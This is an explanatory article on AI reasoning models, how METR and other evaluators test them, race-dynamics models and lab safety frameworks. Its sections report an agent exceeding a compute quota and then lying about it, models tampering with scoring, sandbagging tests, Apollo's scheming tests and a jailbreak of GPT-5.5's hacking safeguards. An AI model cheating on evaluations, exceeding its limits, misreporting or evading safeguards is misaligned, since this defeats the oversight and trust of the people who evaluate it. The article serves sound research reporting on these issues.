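# The race between AI labs to build reasoning and planning systems, and what it does to safety

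## What reasoning models are, and why testing them takes time

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely used one in September 2024, and the leading AI developers have since competed to build models that work through hard problems, make plans, and act on a computer for hours or days. The same companies test their models for dangers, usually before release, but testing takes time that a company in a race may not want to spend. So people inside and outside these companies argue about whether competition reduces the time and care that developers give to safety, and by how much.

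A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. OpenAI, in San Francisco, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and call their models Claude. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and builds Gemini. Elon Musk started xAI, which makes Grok, in 2023. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known in the field for Llama, a family of models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone could download. The founder of a Chinese hedge fund set up DeepSeek, which also publishes its models' weights.

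A few external evaluators test the same models. METR, a research nonprofit, focuses on how much a model can do on its own. Apollo Research focuses on deception, Pattern Labs on hacking, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on several kinds of misuse. They depend heavily on the labs. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models between March 2023 and September 2026, of which 12 were done in partnership with the developer and the other three concern Chinese models. METR takes no payment, but it uses access and computing credit that the companies provide. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text of the report. METR (2026) disclosed this and said it had changed no conclusions as a result.

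### From predicting text to writing out steps

Training begins with text prediction. Developers feed text to a neural network, which is a very large formula with billions of adjustable weights. The network assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. An algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights to make that word more probable. After trillions of these comparisons, the network can continue almost any text plausibly and has learned much of what the text is about. But it uses roughly the same amount of computation for every word, so if it has to answer at once, a question that needs ten steps of work gets no more computation than a trivial one.

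Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces outputs, each output gets a score, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Labs first used this to make chatbots helpful, with scores based on people's preferences. To make a reasoning model, they apply it to problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out a long passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then an answer. If the answer is right, training makes the whole passage more likely. Nobody has to mark the individual steps. Reasoning that includes a check or a fresh start leads to a right answer more often, so training reinforces those habits. OpenAI's April 2025 system card (a lab's report on a model's safety tests) for the models o3 and o4-mini describes their training as large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. Training methods vary, and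 most labs keep theirs secret, but DeepSeek published one in January 2025.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score results. It has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the work. It helps less when success is hard to define precisely or when results take a long time to arrive, as with choosing a new research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays this point from MIT Technology Review. Judging whether a model is safe is probably more like choosing a research direction than checking a calculation.

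A reasoning model's answers also depend on test-time compute, the computation it does when someone gives it a problem. Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5, but not both.

The simplest way to use more computation is to generate one long chain of thought. The model writes that there are 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5 and 6 multiples of both, and gets 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. Then it tries the same method on the numbers 1 to 15. The method gives 7, but listing the numbers that qualify (3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12) gives only 6. The model then subtracts the 6 shared multiples from both counts and gets 33 + 20 − 12 = 41, which is correct.

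The user can also run the model five times and take the most common answer. If the answers are 41, 47, 41, 41 and 53, the user takes 41. This works as long as the wrong answers vary, and fails if the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

A third way is to search over branches. A program keeps several partial solutions going. One lists the numbers one by one, another counts multiples, and a third divides the range into blocks of 15. A second model grades the partial solutions, and the program drops the weak ones, extends the promising ones and returns to an earlier step when it gets stuck. The solution that uses blocks finds six suitable numbers in each of the six blocks up to 90, which makes 36, and five more between 91 and 100, for a total of 41 again.

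*We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, a mid-2025 analysis by ARC Prize, which runs a puzzle test for AI, describes labs combining long chains, votes and graders without disclosing which system uses what. It found that as labs stacked these methods, accuracy went up and efficiency went "way down". An early version of o3 scored 75.7% on the puzzles at $200 a puzzle; the version OpenAI later released scored 60.8% at 50 cents. Spending more did not always help, since o3-pro cost about eight times as much as the released o3 and did slightly worse. Models have since far surpassed those scores, but a score still means little unless the tester also gives the budget.

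### Planning, and how METR measures it

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions toward a goal by considering what each would lead to. A chain of thought already contains something like planning, since the model compares approaches. With tools, the model can also act on its choice. Engineers connect it to a command line or a browser through a program called a harness (or scaffold), which passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. If the model is asked to repair a failing program, it can write that the error log would help narrow down the cause, open the log, drop its first guess and try another. People in the field call a model combined with tools in this way an agent.

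Early reasoning models planned unevenly. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sorted two models' failed attempts by cause. A version of GPT-4 that predated reasoning models failed 12 times out of 31 because it kept repeating an action that had not worked. OpenAI's o1 did so in only 2 of 32 failures, but it gave up too early in 16. The comparison is rough because o1 was failing at harder tasks. Pattern Labs saw o3 show some strategic planning in hacking challenges, but also change its whole strategy after small setbacks.

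Systems that plan can misbehave in new ways. In an Apollo Research test reported in the same OpenAI system card, an agent was given 100 computing credits, too few for its task, and told not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500. When an administrator asked about this, it claimed to have stayed within the limit. A chatbot without tools could have told the same lie, but it could not have changed the quota.

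To measure how much an agent can carry through, METR uses the time horizon: the length, in human working time, of the tasks that a model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues had skilled people and AI agents attempt the same 170 or so tasks, mostly in software. One takes a person three seconds (pick the shell script from four file names), another 56 minutes (write a program that converts data from one format to another), another eight hours (speed up a tool for testing trading strategies). They then fitted a curve for each model:

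$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time people need for the task, and β sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into one half. So the model succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*, its time horizon.

GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates as it measures new models. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. The horizon is a measure of how hard the tasks are, not of how long the model works, which is usually several times less. It also depends on the success rate required. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of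 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and about 15 minutes at 80%. The human times come from people new to the material. On a set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure for METR in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Relaying a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by then models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and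 that its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

The trend is more trustworthy than any single figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

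### What a safety evaluation involves

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do dangerous things, tends to misbehave, or can be made to ignore its safeguards. The time horizon is relevant to the first kind of test, because a model that can work alone for long stretches could do more harm.

Before testing a model, somebody has to build the tasks, each with instructions, files to work on and a way of scoring, and show that each one is possible. For the 2025 time horizon paper, people spent 2,529 hours attempting tasks, more than a year of full-time work for one person, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. As models improve, testers also need harder tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its set in January 2026 and noted that even the new one had few tasks beyond the latest models. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026), in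 *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long people would need for them. METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. Longer tasks would help, but it takes a week to time one person on a week-long task.

When a model arrives, evaluators try to get the best performance they can from it, which they call elicitation. They choose a harness and adjust it on a small practice set. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that a model may finish a task in a harness that saves progress and retries failed steps, even if it never does in a simpler one. Performance also depends on how many tokens (pieces of text) the model is allowed to use. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit from 10 million to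 100 million in a hacking test, performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit, so even that result is only a lower bound on what the models can do.

Some failures have nothing to do with a model's ability. For example, the harness cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds or submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. In its guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024) calls these failures spurious and recommends either fixing the problem and running the task again or counting the run as a success. Failures with no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, should still count as failures. Somebody has to read every run that fell short of the top score to tell the two kinds apart. METR presented this scheme as informed guesswork and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with it.

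To measure a model's time horizon, METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Even with the tasks already built, METR takes at least one to two weeks per model to get from setting up access to the final figure. The runs could in theory be done in a day, but equipment breaks or tasks need repair.

Reading transcripts can change a test's result substantially because models sometimes cheat. In one task, o3 had to make a piece of code run faster, and in 5 of 24 attempts it tampered with the scoring instead, such as by altering the timer. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested on its standard harness. METR put its time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if those runs were excluded. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

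Models may also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by letting it know that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found signs in its chain of thought that it suspected its alignment was being tested, and it found none in the comparison runs. OpenAI treats the result as reassuring but warns against reading too much into it.

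Safeguards need their own tests, run by people who try to break them. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a single trick that made GPT-5.5 give forbidden hacking help for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They then used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a harness that kept the trick working from one step to the next. Testers using only simple prompts could have missed how serious the weakness was.

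The lab may still be training the model while outsiders test it. Labs save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and outsiders often start on an early one. METR, for example, tested earlier checkpoints of o3 than the one OpenAI released. A later checkpoint may be more capable or behave differently, so a careful evaluator repeats at least part of the work.

A chatbot is quicker to test, because an evaluator only has to send it a question and judge the answer. With a reasoning model that uses tools, the evaluator has to try several budgets and harnesses, wait for long runs to finish, and look for cheating in long transcripts. Reading the chain of thought saves some of that time. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI reviewer went through GPT-5's reasoning for METR, caught many cases of cheating and helped show that the model was probably not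 sandbagging. But this works only if the lab shares the chain of thought and has not trained the model to make it look innocent.

Even with plenty of time before release, testers could not resolve every concern. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to hide its misbehavior. METR thinks that finding out would require deep access to the lab's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test does not provide.

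## What was predicted and promised before reasoning models, 2016 to mid-2024

Years before reasoning models existed, researchers expected competition to crowd out safety work. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presented an early formal model of the problem. They used it to study how many precautions a team would take if it badly wanted to build a powerful AI first. The paper appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

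### A model of a race

Each team in the model has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then works with probability equal to the winner's own *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it loses when a rival wins. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

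Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.6, so each team values its own success at 1 and the other's at 0.4. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without tempting the second team to overtake. If the leader picks a safety level of 0.5, the second team has to go just below 0.2 to win. Its AI would then work about 20% of the time, which is worth about 0.2 to it. If the second team stays behind, the leader's AI works half the time, which is also worth 0.2 to the second team, so overtaking gains it nothing. If the leader picked 0.6, the second team could win at just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.24 it would get by staying behind. The leader therefore picks 0.5, and half of such races end in disaster.

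In general, if Δ is the lead, the leader's safety level is

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

A leader with the same lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.3 can take every precaution. If the two teams are level, the winner takes no precautions, however small the enmity.

To get the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues let each team's capability fall at random between zero and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill decides the race and cutting precautions gains little. A maximum near zero means that risk-taking decides it, and then every team drops its precautions. With a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

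| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race riskier, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

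Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that a race is always safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. When capabilities are public, a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. Public knowledge can still be safer than each team knowing only its own capabilities, if enmity between teams is low and skill matters little.

They advised reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They also advised favoring technical approaches in which skimping on safety saves little time.

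The percentages are not forecasts. In the model, the race ends with one winner, and precautions neither attract customers nor prevent lawsuits. A company that sells a new AI model every few months and wants repeat customers is in a different position. The theoretical model is most relevant if one lab could gain a lead the others could never close.

### When cooperation pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies and governments can change the incentives that make a race dangerous. They pointed out that drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet don't normally fall into a race to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts safety because it expects the others to. Their most plausible explanation was that regulation, lawsuits and customers make unsafe products costly for drug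 companies.

They thought these pressures were weaker for AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and regulators may not be able to either. Much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product. A court cannot make a company pay more than it has, so the company has too little reason to worry about the worst outcomes.

Their analysis starts with two companies that each choose whether to develop AI responsibly. For either company, let *a* be the payoff if both are careful, *b* if it is careful and the other is not, *c* if it is careless and the other is careful, and *d* if both are careless. If it thinks the other will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is rational when

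$$pa + (1-p)b > pc + (1-p)d$$

With the made-up values *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, being careful is worth 3*p* and being careless is worth 3*p* + 1, so both companies are careless whatever they expect of each other. Each gets 1, when both would have gotten 3 by being careful.

Suppose customers leave a company that is less careful than its rival, so *c* falls to 2. Being careful is then the better choice if *p* is above one half. If the careful company also loses less when its rival is not careful, so *b* rises to 0.5, being careful is better if *p* is above one third.

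Askell and colleagues drew five conditions for cooperation from the inequality, one for each letter. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain a lot when everyone is careful, lose little if they are careful and a rival is not, gain little by being careless when a rival is careful, and do badly when everyone is careless. Close competition makes cooperation harder, because a small shortcut can then decide who leads. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to cooperate, because one that cuts corners can expect its rivals to do the same later. But if AI advances very quickly, there may be few repeat dealings.

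Companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on products, but each needs to know whether the others are doing the same. Askell and colleagues admitted that this may be unclear in practice. They also assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which is not always true, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If being first is worth little, a company has less reason to cut back on safety.

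Their advice that labs be more open, because openness builds trust, seems to conflict with the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which knowing more about rivals usually makes things worse. But the race model is about knowing how capable a rival is, while trust depends more on knowing how careful it is. A lab could try to show how careful it is without revealing how capable it is, though a detailed report on a model's dangerous capabilities reveals some of both.

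Other industries have tried to regulate themselves, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compared the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants. Experts generally consider the nuclear body more successful. One possible reason is that a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties.

Antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding, is another obstacle. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an antitrust case can discourage labs from working together on safety, even if the fear has no legal basis. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on what was allowed.

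### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI had already made a promise that would lower enmity. In its 2018 charter, the company said that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and it worried about a late race to build them "without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

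A team that meant this promise would have zero enmity toward a rival that qualified, and in the race model a team with no enmity gains nothing by cutting precautions to win. But OpenAI did not specify who would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious or estimate its chances, and a company in a close race has good reason to rate its competitors poorly on both. The promise also covered only the end of the race. Until then, according to the charter, OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy "alone would be insufficient".

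OpenAI repeated the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, listing it and a cap on investors' returns among the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI dropped the promise from the principles it published in April 2026.

### The first safety frameworks

Between September 2023 and May 2024, three labs published safety frameworks, which could apply much sooner than the charter clause. A safety framework is a lab's policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The lab tests its models during training for early signs of a dangerous capability, and if the signs appear before the safeguards are ready, it is supposed to stop. The idea came from ARC Evals (now called METR), which Anthropic credited when it announced the first such policy. All three labs have since rewritten their frameworks.

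Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

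Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to secure the weights so that criminals were unlikely to be able to steal them and a state could do so only at great expense. It could release the model only if leading experts had spent dozens of hours on each type of threat trying to get seriously dangerous help from it, and had failed. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay the release if it could not meet these conditions in time, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to.

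Anthropic said it would test for warning signs every three months and each time effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to set the tests so that a model would trigger them well before it was dangerous.

Anthropic's levels measured how much danger a model added to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it said, it left other companies' models out of this comparison, so that it could not excuse a dangerous release by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous model. But it also said it might loosen its rules substantially, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's board could also change the policy at any time, after consulting a trust that the company had set up to help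 oversee it.

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, OpenAI said it would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; and autonomy. It would score each model with and without safeguards. With safeguards, every score had to be medium or lower for OpenAI to release the model, and high or lower for OpenAI to develop it further. For example, a model that could find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended software on its own would score high for hacking. OpenAI could release it only with safeguards that lowered the score to medium, which might include limiting access to trusted users.

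Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chose, made the final decision on releases, which the board could overrule. An internal safety group gave advice but could not block a release. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz was glad the framework existed and thought it better than expected. But Mowshowitz found it vague in several places, thought the critical thresholds were too high, and warned that it would work only if OpenAI followed its spirit and did not game the measurements.

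Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, was the least binding. It listed seven "critical capability levels", such as being able to help an amateur carry out severe cyberattacks or to speed up AI research significantly. The lab aimed to test its models every three months of fine-tuning and every time effective compute had grown sixfold. If a model came close to one of the levels before the safeguards were ready, the lab would put it on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise test, so it could respond to a warning by testing again. The lab had not yet decided which safeguards each level required.

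In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described the risks as beyond the reach of the models of the time. They aimed to have the framework fully in place by early 2025, so it was unlikely to delay a release before then. They also acknowledged that stronger safeguards might slow innovation.

These promises required little of the labs at first, because no lab thought its current models had crossed the threshold where they applied. Anthropic expected its level 3 rules to become difficult constraints within a year or two. In a close race, a lab that kept to such rules would have to let a less careful rival overtake it, and no lab had yet faced that choice.

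### The Seoul commitments and outside testing

Governments tried to get the rivals to make similar promises at the same time. On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, but not DeepSeek. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government's press release.

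Askell and colleagues had recommended something similar, because a company has less to fear from being careful if its rivals have promised the same. But each company would set its own limit, with input from governments "as appropriate". The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalties. They called for results from outside evaluators only "as appropriate", and asked each company to explain how outsiders took part, "if at all". A company therefore had little way of knowing whether its rivals were keeping their word.

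Outside evaluators could have helped with that, but they had little access to the models. ARC Evals tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but seems to have had no such access to new models over the following year. The labs also hired outside experts to spend some hours trying to get dangerous answers out of a model, which is useful but much less thorough than running a large set of tests built for the purpose. Google DeepMind let outside groups test two Gemini models before release, but only with safety training in place, and did not let them retrain the models. When a model refused to help, testers could therefore learn little about what a thief could do with its weights.

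At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The labs' frameworks committed them to little outside checking. OpenAI promised that independent auditors would check its scores, but its own safety group, leadership or board would decide when. Google DeepMind said only that it would "explore" how to involve independent third parties. Anthropic mentioned outside audits only among its early ideas for level 4.

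The American government's institute reached a formal agreement with OpenAI on August 29, 2024, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). About two weeks later, OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

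## OpenAI's o1 and the start of the reasoning race, September to December 2024

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, on September 12, 2024. The full o1 followed on December 5. OpenAI kept most of the training method secret, but the ideas behind it were several years old.

### Where the method came from

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. A neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program used those guesses to decide which lines of play to explore further. AlphaZero, a successor, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Training adjusted the network to favor the moves that the search had selected, which made the next search stronger. The introduction to Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's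 o1 Research Team* describes combining this kind of learning with language models as "a holy grail for many leading AI labs".

At each step, a written argument can continue in far more ways than a game of Go, and while Go's rules settle who has won, usually no rule decides whether an argument is any good. But some questions have known answers, and Zelikman, Wu and colleagues used these in *STaR* (2022) to train a model on its own reasoning. They showed GPT-J, a small open model, ten worked examples and had it write out its reasoning on thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that reached the right answer, trained the model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led there, and trained it on that reasoning with the hint removed.

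One of their tests used common-sense questions, such as where you put your grapes just before checking out (in a grocery cart). GPT-J got 72.5% right after this training, 12.5 points more than when they trained it to answer directly. A model 30 times larger, trained to answer directly, got 73.0%.

The procedure approximates reinforcement learning with the goal of maximizing

$$J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\big]$$

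Here $y_i$ is the right answer to question *i*, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the answer the model reaches after writing out its reasoning. The term in brackets is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't, so *J* is the expected number of right answers. An attempt that ends in a wrong answer gives training nothing to reinforce, so Zelikman and colleagues could discard it.

This training also reinforces bad reasoning when it leads to a right answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a grader for solutions to competition mathematics problems. One grader was trained only on whether each solution's final answer was right. The other was trained on 800,000 individual steps that people had labeled good, bad or unclear. It estimates the chance that each step is correct and multiplies those chances to score the solution. A solution with five steps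 at 95% each scores 0.77, while one with four steps at 99% and one at 20% scores 0.19.

They then generated many solutions to each problem and used each grader to pick the best one. The step grader picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. It beat the other grader and a majority vote, and its advantage grew with the number of solutions. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI also saw a safety benefit, because rewarding individual steps encourages reasoning that people can follow and approve of. They did not use their grader to train the model that wrote the solutions, but called doing so a natural next step. Lightman later worked on o1.

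### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), large-scale reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one wasn't working. OpenAI did not disclose what it rewarded, which problems it used or how much computation the training took.

Outsiders had to guess how OpenAI's reasoning models worked. ARC Prize speculated that the models searched over many chains of thought while a second model judged the chains, much as AlphaZero searched over moves. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a simpler account, in which o1 had learned to search within a single chain of thought and had no separate search program. OpenAI's own description fits the simpler account better.

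OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its main model at the time. These are the results with one attempt per question, except for Codeforces, where each model could submit up to ten programs per problem:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, an exam for top American high school mathematicians | 9% | 45% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond, expert-level science questions | 51% | 73% | 77% |
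| Codeforces programming contests, rank among human competitors | 11th percentile | 62nd percentile | 89th percentile |

On the AIME math exam, o1 scored 83% when its answer was the most common of 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring function chose from 1,000 attempts. A score of 93% would have placed it among the top 500 students in the United States. Customers at first got o1-preview rather than o1. On some writing tasks, OpenAI's human judges did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o.

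OpenAI also published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, one against the computation spent on reinforcement learning and the other against test-time compute. Accuracy rose steadily on both. The compute scale was logarithmic, so each further gain required multiplying the computation. In the forum thread *OpenAI o1*, one commenter worked out that repeated guessing would produce a similar curve, provided the model always recognized a right answer when it found one. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *N* attempts is

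$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If the model solves a problem one time in ten, making ten attempts raises its chance of solving it at least once from 10% to 65%. For a problem it solves one time in a hundred, it needs a hundred attempts to reach 63%. Each tenfold increase in attempts makes the model likely to solve another batch of harder problems.

Users could not see o1's chain of thought, only a model-written summary of it. OpenAI said it wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs of manipulation, so it could not train the model to keep that text within its content rules, and it did not want to show users unfiltered text. Besides this safety reason, it also cited "competitive advantage". Several people in the forum thread took this to mean that rivals could have trained their own models on o1's reasoning and avoided much of the cost. Hiding the text protected OpenAI's lead, but it also stopped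 outside researchers from checking how o1 reached its answers.

### Why o1 sped up the competition

Before o1, labs made their models more capable mainly by training larger ones on more text, which meant building bigger computing clusters and often took more than a year. With o1's approach, a lab could instead apply reinforcement learning to a model it already had, then improve the results further by letting the model think for longer. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, where it scored 213 points with the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

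Scores on ARC Prize's puzzles took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, and then OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024. By December 20, OpenAI's rivals Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team had all released similar models, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Live blog* (2024). METR later tested the full version of DeepSeek's model, which came out in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (METR, 2025) put it at roughly the level of the best models of September 2024, a lag of about four months.

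OpenAI gained a small lead with o1, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a small lead takes few precautions. Faster releases also left less time to test each model.

### What outside testers could learn in the time they had

METR had about ten days with o1-preview and o1-mini before their release. It found that the models did no better than the best public model it had tested, but it could not confidently set an upper limit on their abilities. Small changes to the harness had improved their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. In a forum thread, one person asked why ten days wasn't enough, since METR could presumably plug a new model into its existing tests. Another worried that if it takes weeks to work out how to test a new kind of model, the warning may come too late.

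METR had the same trouble with the full o1. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's findings from OpenAI's system card in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. In a harness adapted to it, o1 did about as well as people who had two hours per task. But METR judged that about 70% of o1's failures were probably spurious, such as tool misuse, and METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training.

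Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 runs and 70% of its 60 failures are spurious. Under its guidelines, METR would either repair and repeat those 42 runs or count them as successes, so the model's real score could be anywhere from 40% to 82%. Mowshowitz expected easy repairs to raise the score a lot. A METR researcher replied that METR defined "spurious" broadly and that, with earlier models, a little effort had fixed about half of such failures.

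The American and British AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) also tested o1, giving it ten attempts at each of 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 45% of them at least once, compared with 35% for the best other model. On the British institute's own challenges, o1 did worse than the best other model at the easier level (79% against 90%) and equally well at the next (46%). The early version they tested had trouble using tools, so the institutes adapted their testing harnesses to help it recover from errors. They expected users to find further ways to improve its performance, given more time.

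Apollo Research tested whether o1-preview could scheme, which means pursuing a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. It concluded that the model had the basic abilities for simple scheming. In some tests, o1-preview pretended to share its developers' aims, or altered data to make a forbidden action look acceptable. But Apollo had prompted the model to misbehave, so the tests don't show how often it would scheme in ordinary use. One forum commenter had taken the results as evidence that models develop dangerous strategies unprompted, but withdrew that conclusion after learning about the prompts.

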